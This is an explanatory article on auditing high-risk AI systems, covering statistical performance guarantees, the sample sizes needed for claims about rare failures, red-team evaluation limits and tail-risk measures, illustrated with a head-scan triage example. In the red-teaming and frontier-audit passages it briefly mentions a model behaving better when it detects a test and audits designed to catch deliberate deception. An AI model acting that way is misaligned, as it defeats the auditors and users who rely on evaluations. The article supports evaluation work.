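# Risk-sensitive auditing of high-risk AI systems and performance guarantees for users

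## What a risk-sensitive audit is and what a performance guarantee says

In a risk-sensitive audit of an AI system, the auditor uses the severity of possible errors to decide which cases to test, what to measure and what counts as a pass. The audit produces a performance guarantee, which is a claim, at a stated confidence, that a named measure of failure stays within a limit for a stated population and version of the system. Ordinary benchmarks usually report a single average that weights all errors equally, without guaranteeing performance on future cases.

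*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically against standards fixed beforehand. Risk-sensitive auditing is a recent proposal. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) calls for it as a way to give users concrete guarantees in high-risk settings, and treats the audit as a statistical question of how likely a deployed system is to violate a stated constraint. Here, a use is "high-risk" if a wrong output can injure someone or deprive them of a job, a public service or their liberty. EU law has its own list of high-risk uses.

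### Why "95% accurate" is not enough

Suppose a hospital buys a model that flags urgent head scans, so that radiologists read those first. The vendor advertises it as 95% accurate.

The percentage of scans a product gets right is a poor measure of how well it detects bleeding. Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, collected the output of three commercial products on 3,902 emergency head scans from a Stockholm hospital, 176 of which showed bleeding. The weakest product found 108 of the bleeds, missed 68 and raised 105 false alarms, so it was right on 3,729 scans, or 95.6%. A program that never flagged anything would have been right on 3,726 scans, or 95.5%, only three fewer.

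Accuracy counts a missed bleed and a false alarm equally, although a missed bleed is worse. Järlevi and colleagues regard a false alarm as fairly easy to correct with a follow-up examination, though it can do serious harm if it leads a doctor to withhold blood thinners from an older patient. Accuracy also gives a small, shallow bleed the same weight as a massive one, and it doesn't show which patients the errors affect. *Artificial intelligence in neurovascular surgery* cites an evaluation of stroke software that found more than 87.3% of blockages in the first segment of a major brain artery but only 69.2% in the next segment. Patients with blockages in that second segment may still benefit from having the clot removed, but the software is less likely to flag them.

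Now let the vendor of the hospital's model make a better claim: it misses at most 5% of urgent scans. This at least names the error that matters most. It is also ambitious. The best of the three Stockholm products missed 9.7% of the bleeds. The radiologists who read the scans first, typically residents, missed 13.6%, and the board-certified second readers 4.5%. (All of these figures may be slightly kind, since nobody re-examined the scans that both radiologists and all three products had called clear.)

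### Loss, risk and the calibration sample

A loss is a number for how bad one output is, usually from 0 for harmless to 1 for worst. Suppose the hospital assigns 1 to a missed bleed, 0.02 to a false alarm and 0 to a correct answer. These weights are invented, and choosing real ones is a medical and moral judgment. Risk, in the statistical sense, is the expected loss over the cases the system will be used on, and the average loss on a test set estimates it. On the Stockholm counts, the average loss is 0.005 for the best product, 0.018 for the weakest and 0.045 for the program that never flags anything, although the last two were level on accuracy.

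Outside statistics, "risk" is used more loosely. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes risk assessment as understanding the severity and likelihood of a potential harm. Expected loss multiplies the two, so a frequent nuisance and a rare death can have the same expected loss. One remedy is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases.

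How does anyone get from past scans to a promise about the next one? Hulsman, Comte and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection*, did it for a model that looks for nodules, small growths that may be cancer, in lung scans. The model gives each suspicious spot a confidence score, and a threshold λ decides which spots the radiologist sees. Lowering λ means fewer misses and more false alarms. The loss on a scan is the fraction of its nodules that the model missed. To set λ, Hulsman and colleagues use a calibration sample: *n* labelled scans that played no part in training. They take the highest λ for which

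$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat{R}(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha,$$

where $\hat{R}(\lambda)$ is the average loss on the calibration sample and α is the limit. The extra 1/(*n*+1) amounts to counting the next scan as a total miss, just in case. The expected loss on a new scan is then at most α. Put for a radiologist: the model should miss at most α of the nodules per scan, on average over future scans. This version of the method needs a loss that can only move one way as the threshold moves. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the same kind of guarantee to bounded losses that go up and down, provided the procedure for choosing the threshold is stable enough.

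The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that reordering the calibration scans and the new scan would not change their joint probabilities. If the hospital calibrates on one maker's scanners and then buys another's, this assumption may well fail, and nothing in the formula would show that it had.

A second limitation is that the guarantee is an average over calibration samples as well as over patients. A hospital that draws an unusually easy sample will set its threshold too high and have too many misses for as long as it keeps that threshold. A confidence level addresses this by stating how often the procedure would give a true bound if it were repeated on fresh samples. It is not the probability that a particular vendor's claim is true. Requiring high confidence makes the test stricter. With 400 urgent scans and a 5% limit, the rule above allows 19 misses, because 20/401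 is just under 5%. The exact test that *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) applies at 97.5% confidence allows 11.

### The six elements of a guarantee

deVadoss proposes that regulators treat conformity as a failure rate under a declared mix of cases, at a declared confidence, within a declared scope, until a declared expiry. That gives a good checklist. A usable guarantee needs a measure, a limit, a population with an operating domain (the uses, inputs and conditions it covers), a confidence level, a system version, and a date or event on which it lapses. "Misses at most 5% of urgent scans" has a limit and half a measure.

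A guarantee that a detector "misses 5%" is incomplete, because the percentage can be calculated in more than one way. Hulsman and colleagues describe a detector that finds 9 of 10 nodules in one scan and 1 of 2 in another. It found 83% when pooled over nodules but 70% when averaged over scans, and the pooled figure obscures the poor result for the patient with two nodules. The measure must also specify who decides what counts as a nodule. Hulsman and colleagues' own model found 91.35% of the nodules that at least three radiologists had marked, with 2.25 false alarms per scan, but it could not efficiently detect nodules that only one radiologist had marked.

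A limit on missed cases is worth little without a second limit on false alarms, because a model that flags every scan misses no cases.

The population matters for the same reason. FDA (2026), a clearance file from the US Food and Drug Administration, covers a tool that looks for eleven urgent findings in body scans. The test set for each finding was about half positive. For abscesses, the tool flagged 95% of the positives and correctly left 95.7% of the negatives unflagged, so about 96% of its flags were right. If abscesses were as rare as bleeds were in Stockholm, only about half the flags would be right at the same two rates. Operating domains can be narrow, too. FDA (2025) restricts a chest X-ray tool to patients aged 22 or older and warns that it may perform differently on spinal fractures when the patient is lying down, since the test used only upright images.

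A tool's "version" has to include its threshold, because changing the threshold changes the miss rate even when the model stays the same. In testing, the chest X-ray tool missed 2.9% of collapsed lungs at a threshold of 0.200 and 9.3% at 0.400. A claim that it misses at most 5% would fit the first result and contradict the second.

A guarantee can lapse because of an event as well as on a set date. As an example of lapsing, deVadoss points to aviation, where an airworthiness certificate stays effective only while the owner keeps up the required maintenance.

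With all six in place, the vendor's claim might read as follows (the details are invented):

> Version 3.2, at its factory threshold, misses at most 5% of urgent scans. A scan counts as urgent if two of three independent radiologists call it urgent. The guarantee covers emergency head CTs of adults at the hospitals and on the scanner models listed. The procedure used to calculate the 5% bound gives a true bound at least 95% of the time. The guarantee expires after twelve months, or sooner if the model, the threshold or the scanners change.

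This would not fit on a brochure. But a hospital could test it, and could tell when it had stopped applying.

### Where severity comes in

An audit can have all six of those elements without being risk-sensitive. deVadoss treats every failure as equally harmful and calls severity weights a straightforward extension. An audit can account for severity in the loss, the choice of cases, or the pass mark.

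The hospital could set the loss at 1 for a missed large bleed and 0.3 for a missed shallow one. The algebra is straightforward, but radiologists, managers and patients will probably find it hard to agree on the 0.3.

The choice of cases matters because a random sample contains few of the rare ones. In a simulation by deVadoss, a system fails 2% of the time in general but 15% of the time for a group that makes up 1% of cases. An audit of 400 random cases, about four of them from that group, has an 85% chance of passing the system against a 5% failure limit. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Auditing Algorithmic Risk* recommends first listing the ways the system could hurt particular people, then auditing one use at a time, highest stakes first. For the scan model, that means deliberately collecting the dangerous and easily missed bleeds. The auditor must then reweight the results before reporting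 an overall miss rate, because the test set no longer has the same mix of cases as the hospital's patients.

The pass mark can rise with the stakes. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) states this rule for AI agents, systems that take actions on a user's behalf. An agent may take an action *a* without asking only if the probability that the action meets all its conditions is at least α(R(*a*)), where R(*a*) scores the action's severity and the threshold α never falls as severity rises. For scans, the hospital might accept a 5% miss rate for one finding but only 1% for a more serious one.

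In practice, the performance target often doesn't vary with the severity of the condition. The body-scan tool in the 2026 FDA file had to correctly identify at least 80% of positives and at least 80% of negatives for each of its eleven findings. The target was the same for diverticulitis as for intestinal ischemia, in which bowel tissue can die for want of blood. The tool caught between 94% and 99.3% of cases of each finding, but a product that missed one case in five would also have met the target for positives. This tool at least had a numerical target. Piorkowski, Hind and Richards (2022), in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments*, found that AI regulations had not yet specified what values any measure should reach, whereas US law limits the kilowatt-hours a refrigerator may use in a year.

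### Three things called a guarantee

A vendor who tells the hospital that performance is "guaranteed" could mean a statistical bound, a regulatory declaration or a contractual promise to pay. Having one of these does not imply having the others.

The bound is what the formulas above deliver. It follows from data and assumptions, and if the assumptions fail nobody owes anybody anything.

A regulatory declaration is a formal statement that a product meets legal requirements. According to Verma and colleagues, a high-risk system in the EU carries a CE label with a signed declaration of conformity, and in some cases an independent organisation called a notified body checks the documentation and how the developer built the system. deVadoss objects that this procedure provides no confidence level or expiry date. In the United States, FDA clearance of the two tools above means the agency found them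 substantially equivalent to a product already on the market. All three Stockholm products had both CE marking and FDA clearance, and they missed 9.7%, 36.4% and 38.6% of the bleeds.

With a contractual promise, the vendor agrees to refund or compensate the hospital if the miss rate exceeds 5%. A vendor can make this promise without testing the system and set a price that covers the risk of paying out. Regulators may not review the promise. The FDA clearance letter states that the agency's device center does not evaluate contract liability warranties. The money would go to the hospital, and other law would determine whether a patient with a missed bleed received any of it. Insurance connects statistical bounds to payments. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, notes that some insurers exclude AI harms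 altogether and expects audits to supply the standardized, quantifiable risk data that insurers need to offer coverage.

### Who audits, and what they can see

The developer builds the scan model and the hospital deploys it. Radiologists are its users, and patients are the people it affects. A regulator decides whether it may be sold. The auditor can be almost any of these parties or an outsider. Internal audits are cheaper, as Piorkowski and colleagues observe, but they raise conflicts of interest, and external audits risk leaking proprietary information.

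Access differs as well. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, separate black-box access, in which the auditor can only query the system and observe its outputs, from white-box access to its inner workings and outside-the-box access to training data, documentation and internal test results. Grey-box access lies between black and white. Vadlamani and colleagues match auditors to the access they typically get, and their scheme fits the scan example like this:

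| Auditor | In the scan example | Usual access |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team | The vendor's own testers | White-box |
| Trusted third party | A testing firm under contract | Grey-box |
| Regulator | The FDA or another authority | Grey-box or white-box |
| Outside researchers and civil society | The Stockholm radiologists | Black-box |
| Users | Radiologists at the hospital | Black-box |

Patients typically see less than any of these. The hospital has a record of what its own patients turned out to have, which the developer may lack.

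*From Transparency to Accountability and Back (2024)* argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system being examined. Earlier that year, Casper and colleagues argued that a rigorous audit needs more, since auditors with more access can mount stronger attacks and design better-aimed tests, and that every audit should disclose what access the auditors had. The disagreement matters less for a claim like "misses at most 5%", because most of the evidence comes from running the model on well-chosen scans. But outputs alone cannot establish whether those scans were already in the training data, or whether the hospital will get the same model that was tested. The Stockholm team sent its scans to the vendors and collected the results, so it had to rely on the vendors to run the product they sell. Two of the three vendors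 also asked for anonymity, so a hospital reading the study cannot tell which products to avoid.

*Frontier AI Auditing* defines four assurance levels of increasing audit depth. Lower levels are appropriate where a mistaken audit would do less harm. At the lowest level, auditors work for a few weeks, use mostly black-box access and accept much of what the company says about itself. At the highest, they audit continuously and try to catch deliberate deception. Auditors don't check that the audited model is the deployed one until the second level, which takes months.

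## How many tests a claim about rare failures needs

An auditor can often estimate a system's average accuracy from a few hundred test cases, but checking a claim about rare failures can take thousands or even billions.

### The zero-failure bound

Let *p* be the scan model's true miss rate, and suppose the hospital tests it on *n* independent urgent scans. The chance that the model flags all of them is $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that *p* is at most 5%, the hospital needs enough scans that a model missing exactly 5% would have no more than a 5% chance of a clean run:

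$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

That takes 59 scans. For "at most 0.1%" it takes 2,995.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so the number of failure-free tests needed is about 3/*p*. Equivalently, *n* tests without a failure support a limit of about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A limit ten times lower requires ten times as many tests.

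These counts include only urgent scans. If urgent scans were as rare as bleeds were in Stockholm, the hospital would have to review about 1,300 emergency head scans to find 59 urgent ones, and about 66,000 to find 2,995. The larger set would be seventeen times the size of the Stockholm study, and radiologists would have to establish the right answer for every scan.

Demanding a clean run is also hard on good products. A model that misses only 2% of urgent scans has a 30% chance of getting through 59 without a miss. A fairer test uses more scans and tolerates some misses, and for that the auditor needs the Clopper–Pearson bound. After *k* misses in *n* scans, the upper bound is the value of *p* at which *k* or fewer misses would have had only a 5% chance:

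$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}p^{j}(1-p)^{n-j}=0.05.$$

When *k* = 0, this is the zero-failure bound. One miss in 59 scans raises the bound from 5% to 7.8%. To support a claim of "at most 5%", the hospital needs 93 scans if it sees one miss and 124 if it sees two. deVadoss's limit of 11 misses in 400 scans comes from the same calculation at 97.5% confidence. A model with a 2% miss rate would pass that test 89% of the time.

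The familiar margin of error, two standard errors either side of the estimate, is no use here because with no misses it is zero, whether the hospital tested 59 scans or five. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) rejects it for a similar reason and uses Clopper–Pearson to decide whether a client should accept control software that a vendor delivers as a black box. It counts a trial as failed if the software breaks a safety limit or doesn't finish its task, since otherwise a program could look safe by giving up early. Each trial has a fresh starting state and fresh noise, because the bound assumes independent trials. The bound also assumes that the auditor fixes *n* beforehand, so stopping as soon as the results look good invalidates it.

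### What a clean red-team result can prove

In a red-team evaluation, testers try to get harmful output from a model, often with a fixed list of prompts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the zero-failure arithmetic to eight such lists and related test suites. A model that answers one harmful prompt in 1,000 would still have a 73.1% chance of a clean result on StrongREJECT (313 prompts), a 59.4% chance on AdvBench (520 prompts) and a 12.2% chance on the largest suite (2,100 items). Kaur calls these false-certification probabilities. If the model answered one harmful prompt in 100, its chance of a clean result on AdvBench would be only 0.5%.

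A clean AdvBench run does support a limit of 0.57% on the harm rate, provided the prompts are independent. Kaur also asks how far the result should change anyone's mind, and defines the *evidential ceiling* of an evaluation as the largest factor by which a single result can move the odds between "elevated risk" and "acceptable risk" within a fixed testing budget. Take elevated risk to mean a harm rate of *p* and acceptable risk to mean half that. A clean result on *n* prompts multiplies the odds of elevated risk by

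$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^{n}.$$

For AdvBench, a clean result cuts the odds of elevated risk by a factor of about 14 when *p* is 1%, but only 1.3 when *p* is 0.1%. Rare harms are unlikely to show up whether or not the risk is elevated, so their absence is weak evidence. Relabelling or aggregating the results afterwards can't make that evidence stronger. A stricter judge that also flags borderline answers can help, but it does so by broadening what counts as harm, which raises *p*.

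A test with *n* prompts can cut the odds by a factor of *m* only if the harm rate is above roughly 2 ln(*m*)/*n*. For a factor of two, that rate is about 0.27% with AdvBench and about 1.4 in 100,000 with a budget of 100,000 prompts. Below that rate, Kaur argues, evaluators should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, is that rare, because most of these rates haven't been measured.

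Kaur finds that above a harm rate of 0.133%, a clean AdvBench run is stronger evidence than a single harmful answer. Above 0.27%, however, Kaur points out that a single harmful answer in 520 prompts is evidence for the lower of the two rates being compared, since the higher rate would have produced more. The range in which a clean run outweighs a failure that counts against the model is therefore fairly narrow, from 0.133% to 0.27%.

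How far testing must lower the odds that a model is unsafe depends on the stakes and the evaluator's prior beliefs. If deploying an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the starting odds are even, testing must cut those odds a hundredfold. That takes 915 clean prompts at a 1% harm rate and 92,097 at 0.01%.

A claim about rare failures can often be supported with fewer tests if safe and unsafe systems behave very differently on them. Kaur imagines a red-team campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A single failed campaign then cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine, as much as about 4,400 prompts without a harmful response would at a harm rate of 0.1%. If the campaign also succeeded against 85% of safe models, five failed campaigns would cut the odds by less than that, even though the reported attack success rate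 against unsafe models would still be 90%. These rates are illustrative, and real ones are hard to get because the same campaign has to be run against a model known to be dangerous and one known to be acceptable. A model that behaves better when it detects a test would make the campaign look better at separating safe models from unsafe ones than it is.

For the same reason, it is better to test the scan model on difficult bleeds. As an invented example, suppose an unsafe version misses 30% of small, shallow bleeds and a safe version misses 3%. If the model reads ten such scans without a miss, the odds that it is the unsafe version fall by a factor of 26. On ordinary urgent scans, where the unsafe version misses 5% and the safe version 2.5%, ten scans without a miss lower those odds by a factor of 1.3.

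Dependence between cases pushes the other way. Prompts written from the same template tend to succeed or fail together. With clusters of *m* cases and a correlation of ρ within each, the sample is worth roughly *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent cases. If the hospital's 59 urgent scans came in batches of about ten from the same scanner, with a correlation of 0.1, they would be worth about 31, enough to support a limit of roughly 9% rather than 5%. (Kaur warns that putting the reduced number into the exact formula is only an approximation.)

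Evaluators also have to say whether they are counting prompts or responses. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported harmful responses on 4 of 328 prompts, but the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt. Kaur observes that readers can use the card to estimate a rate per prompt, between 0.33% and 3.09%, but not the rate per response, which is what users would experience.

### The two-stage certificate

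Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose using this sort of calculation to certify high-risk AI. In the first stage, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances the system must handle, such as glare, sensor noise or rephrased text. In the second, the developer estimates the failure rate with two tools, RoMA and gRoMA, that need only black-box access. The system passes if the upper bound on its failure rate is within the authority's limit.

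The separation is the best part of the proposal, because scan data can't determine how many missed bleeds a hospital should tolerate, and a vendor who quietly picks a threshold decides that for everyone. The second stage is much more doubtful.

RoMA measures how stable a network's answer is around one input. For an image, it works like this:

1. Start with an image and make, say, 1,000 copies with small random changes to the pixels, none larger than the agreed size.
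2. Run each copy through the network and record the highest confidence it gives to any wrong label.
3. Test whether those scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, using the Anderson–Darling test. If they don't, rescale them with a standard formula, the Box–Cox transformation, and test again. If they still don't, stop and report no result.
4. Calculate how much of the fitted curve lies above the failure threshold, for example 60% confidence in a wrong label.

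*RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) gives an example in which the scores average 0.499 with a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold of 0.6 is about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, so about 4% of random changes would cause a confident error. The method covers random changes, not an attacker's search for the worst one.

gRoMA extends this to a whole category. It draws sample images from the category, runs RoMA around each one the network classifies correctly, and averages the scores. It then uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of a sample of bounded numbers is likely to stray from the true average, to add an error margin.

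RoMA's validation results are respectable for common failures. Levy and Katz ran it on 10,000 small photographs in ten categories. Before rescaling, the scores followed a normal curve for fewer than 13% of the photographs. With rescaling, RoMA returned a result in 82% of runs in one experiment and 90% in another. The estimated failure rates ranged from 0.6% for trucks to 2.9% for cats.

*Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) compared RoMA's estimates with results from an exact but slow method of counting failures. On six small networks the two agreed to within about one percentage point, but those networks failed often, between 10.6% and 95.4% of the time. On five aircraft collision-avoidance networks, the exact method did not finish within its 24-hour limit, so there was nothing to compare RoMA's estimates with.

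Levy and colleagues also tested two text classifiers on sentences with typing errors, and the scores failed the normality test even after rescaling. The estimated shares of altered sentences handled correctly, 94.44% and 93.94%, were still close to the true values of 94.61% and 93.84%. That is encouraging for checking whether a system fails about 6% of the time, but an error of one percentage point is ten million times larger than a failure-rate limit of 10⁻⁹.

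gRoMA's margin is wide, too. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, used 100 images per category and found robustness scores from 99.52% to 99.91%, with a margin of five percentage points. Taken with its margin, even the best category supports a failure rate of at most about 5.1%, roughly what 59 clean tests would give. And the margin itself depends on an assumption. The scores could in principle lie anywhere from 0 to 100%, and over that range Hoeffding's inequality allows up to a 61% chance of overestimating robustness by more than five points. Levy and colleagues report chances below 0.16% because they assumed a narrower range, five standard deviations either side.

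More basically, gRoMA's score doesn't match a claim like "misses at most 5%", because gRoMA only tests altered versions of images that the network already classifies correctly. The network in that experiment was 93.7% accurate, so the score leaves out its errors on about 6% of unaltered test images. For the hospital, the tool could help show that a correctly flagged bleed stays flagged when the scanner is a little noisy, but it wouldn't count bleeds that the model misses outright.

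### Testing the 10⁻⁹ target

Levy and Perl illustrate the certificate with an automatic emergency braking system and a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per operating hour, which they take from aviation. They write that Hoeffding's inequality lets the developer calculate the required sample size in advance, at 99% confidence, but they don't do the calculation. If the test finds no failures, the inequality gives

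$$n \ge \frac{\ln 100}{2\,(10^{-9})^2} \approx 2.3\times 10^{18}.$$

The zero-failure bound requires far fewer tests, about 4.6 × 10⁹. At a thousand images a second, they would take 53 days instead of 73 million years.

| Limit on the failure rate | Clean tests, 95% confidence | Clean tests, 99% confidence | Hoeffding, no failures, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 | 922 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 23,026 |
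| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 2.3 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3.0 × 10⁹ | 4.6 × 10⁹ | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ |

Hoeffding's inequality requires so many tests because it has to hold for any bounded score, including one that swings between its extremes. A pass/fail score that is nearly always "pass" varies little, so the exact Clopper–Pearson formula needs fewer tests. GS and colleagues use Clopper–Pearson for failures and keep Hoeffding for rewards, which can take many values. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's bounds are very conservative, and warn that developers may have to abandon systems that are safe enough. At 10⁻⁹ the problem is worse, because no developer could finish the test.

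RoMA can estimate the probability of failure without any observed failures. It fits a normal curve to the test scores and calculates the probability from the curve's tail. A failure probability of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to a score six standard deviations above the mean, but the highest of 1,000 scores usually lies a little over three. Beyond that highest score, the estimate depends on the assumption that scores follow a normal curve.

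Suppose one random disturbance in a million makes the braking system ignore a pedestrian. That is a thousand times the limit of 10⁻⁹, if the limit applies to each disturbance. A sample of 1,000 would miss this failure 99.9% of the time, and the fitted curve could still give a probability below the limit. Levy and Katz argue that the normality test guarantees sound results. This seems too strong, because confidence scores lie between 0 and 1 and so can't follow a normal curve exactly, and 1,000 points give almost no information about events that happen once in a billion. Levy and Perl do acknowledge, as a threat to their method, that sampling can miss a narrow, catastrophic weakness.

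The units also differ, because the limit is per hour and RoMA estimates a probability per altered image. A camera that takes 30 frames a second sends the network 108,000 images an hour.

The braking case study doesn't resolve any of this, because it reports no measured certificate. Levy and Perl divide the allowed risk among glare, lens scratches and sensor noise, weight each by how often it occurs, and say the system passes if its failure rate is at most 10⁻⁹. They give no sample size or failure rate for an actual network. The framework would be more convincing with a failure-rate limit of 1%, a representative sample of labelled cases and the Clopper–Pearson bound instead of the fitted curve.

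### Why testing alone falls short, and two ways to need less of it

Software engineers debated this problem decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that they wrote their original paper on the subject because some safety-critical systems were required to have fewer than 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate through testing takes about three billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years on one machine. Showing that automated driving is safe takes so many miles for the same reason. Strictly speaking, the count starts again whenever the software changes.

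In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli conclude that statistical methods cannot quantify the reliability of such software. They also reject two apparent shortcuts. The first is extrapolating from the falling failure rate as engineers fix bugs, which they find still needs too much testing. The second is redundancy, in which engineers run several separately written programs and assume that they fail independently.

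The scan model shows the problem with assuming independence. If two models each miss 5% of urgent scans, and their misses are independent, both miss the same scan only 0.25% of the time. But both may well struggle with the same faint bleeds. To check the 0.25% directly, the hospital would need about 1,200 urgent scans with no joint miss, which removes most of the reduction in testing that independence offered. For a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, nobody can run enough tests to check. Butler and Finelli add that the other arguments for independence are too weak to justify treating it as an axiom.

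Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered whether other evidence, such as good engineering practice and models of the system's structure, could fill the gap. They concluded that combining sources raises the level of reliability engineers can demonstrate, but not by enough. Their argument is about extreme targets and doesn't rule out quantifying software reliability in general. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, shows that this is possible in at least one meaningful case, but doubts it will be practical in every case.

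One way to address the limit on testing is to use prior evidence. In Kaur's framework, at a 1% harm rate, an evaluator who starts with even odds that the model is unsafe needs 915 clean prompts, while one who starts with odds of 1 to 10 needs 458. Each further tenfold improvement in the starting odds saves about the same number. At a harm rate of 10⁻⁹, it would save billions of tests. The conclusion would then rest almost entirely on the prior evidence, so the auditor ought to examine that evidence.

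*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a more disciplined version, in which engineers pair a complex program with a second one simple enough that it may contain no faults. The chance that both fail on a given demand is at most the chance that the complex program fails multiplied by the chance that the simple one has a fault. If each is one in 1,000, the chance that both fail is at most one in a million. About 3,000 tests without a failure would support the complex program's figure at 95% confidence. The simple program's figure is an assessor's judgment after studying its design and any proofs. A large neural network could be the complex program, but it is hardly simple enough to be the second.

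Proofs can also reduce the number of tests needed. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) combines random testing with automated reasoning that can prove a program behaves correctly on whole regions of its input. Suppose a proof covers everything except a region that accounts for a fraction *w* of real use. To show a failure rate of at most τ at 95% confidence, the auditor needs about 3*w*/τ tests from that region, all without a failure. For a limit of 10⁻⁹, leaving one input in 1,000 unproved reduces the number of tests from three billion to three million, and leaving one in a million unproved reduces it to 3,000.

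The saving appears in practice when failures are rare and concentrated. On a small program that classifies server load, Ray and Thakkar's tool, DiSE, needed about 520 runs to decide whether the rate met a threshold, no matter how close the rate was to the threshold within the range tested. Plain sampling had not decided the closest cases after 200,000 runs. But across 126 programs from a verification competition, DiSE did better than plain sampling on 64 and worse on 62.

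Ray and Thakkar also assume that the auditor knows exactly how often each input occurs, but a hospital cannot specify the probability of every possible brain scan. Their tool handles deterministic programs with integer arithmetic, and exact reasoning does not scale easily to neural networks. The exact counting method failed on collision-avoidance networks with only about 300 neurons each. For now, proof could probably reduce testing more for the ordinary software around the scan model, such as the code that sends flagged scans to the top of the queue, than for the model itself.

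### Agents that need several successes

A dangerous task may take an AI agent several steps, and the auditor needs to know what happens when the agent fails at one of them. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses evaluations that divide such a task into milestones and start the agent from a prepared state at each one. In these evaluations, the agent's success is the dangerous event, so a clean record means that it failed every time.

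They use an evaluation by Phuong and colleagues in which two early Gemini models failed all ten unaided attempts at each of four milestones. They want to claim, with 97.5% confidence, that an agent with this record has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task within some number of attempts, where an attempt is one try at one milestone.

If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the record supports that claim for up to 169 attempts. A computer-assisted proof raises this limit to 185. If the agent keeps each milestone it has passed, the same record supports it for only 10.

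The zero-failure bound limits the chance of success at each milestone to 8.8% after forty attempts without a success, if the milestones are equally hard. An agent that loses all progress when it fails needs four successes in a row, which has a chance of about 6 in 100,000. Such a run could begin at *B* − 3 places in *B* attempts, so the chance of at least one run is at most *B* − 3 times that figure, which stays below 1% up to *B* = 169. An agent that keeps its progress needs four successes anywhere in the sequence. The chance of that is 0.8% with 10 attempts and more than 1% with 11.

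To support the claim that an agent has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing a task over a million attempts, an auditor needs about 1,200 failed attempts if the agent loses all progress between attempts, and about 16 million if it keeps all of it. Real tasks may fall between these cases, with progress saved at some milestones. Given enough attempts, an agent will almost certainly get through the short stretches between save points, so the most efficient audit concentrates on the stretches that remain hard to finish. An agent that can save its files and resume where it left off is probably closer to keeping its progress than to losing it.

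These figures also require that the agent has no other route to the goal, and that its chance of success at each milestone in real use never exceeds its chance in the audit, whatever has happened before. The audit cannot check this. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example with two milestones in which one hidden factor makes all attempts in a campaign succeed or all fail. If that factor is favourable 10% of the time, the agent completes both milestones in two attempts 10% of the time, compared with 1% if the attempts were independent. Tests of each milestone in separate, fresh campaigns would show a 10% success rate whether or not attempts within a campaign are independent.

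## Guarantees about the worst outcomes and the worst-served groups

Suppose the hospital has to choose between two models that move urgent scans up the radiologists' queue. Model A delays every urgent scan by half an hour. Model B delays five in every 100 urgent scans by ten hours and the rest not at all. The average delay is half an hour for both, so an audit that reports only averages would rate the models equal.

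### Value at risk and CVaR

Value at risk at the 95% level is the smallest loss that at least 95% of cases stay within. It is half an hour for model A and zero for model B, since exactly 95% of model B's scans suffer no delay, so B is better by this measure. Value at risk does not depend on the size of the losses past its cut-off. It can also jump after a small change in the number of delayed scans. If a sixth scan in every 100 waited ten hours, model B's value at risk would rise from zero to ten hours.

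CVaR at the same level is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, which is half an hour for model A and ten hours for model B. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, give the usual estimate from a sample, which is the average of its largest losses. They also give an equivalent formula from Rockafellar and Uryasev:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{95\%}(L)=\min_{t}\left\{t+\frac{1}{0.05}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(L-t,\,0)\big]\right\}.$$

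For model B, *t* = 0 gives twenty times half an hour, or ten hours. The formula turns a statement about the tail into an ordinary average, which is much easier to control.

A tail measure adds no information when all failures are equally bad. If a miss has a loss of 1 and the model misses 2% of urgent scans, then 40% of the worst 5% of cases are misses and the rest are correct answers. CVaR is therefore 0.4, which is the miss rate divided by 0.05. The hospital learns something new only if the loss is graded, for example by hours of delay or the size of the bleed.

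Training a model to minimize its largest errors can also distort its probabilities. In an example from Löhr and colleagues, the true chances of two outcomes are 80% and 20%. A model penalized for its average error does best by reporting those numbers. A model penalized only for large errors does best by reporting about 61% and 39%. A scan model trained this way might order the queue more safely, but its score would mislead a radiologist who read it as the probability of a bleed.

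### Conformal risk control

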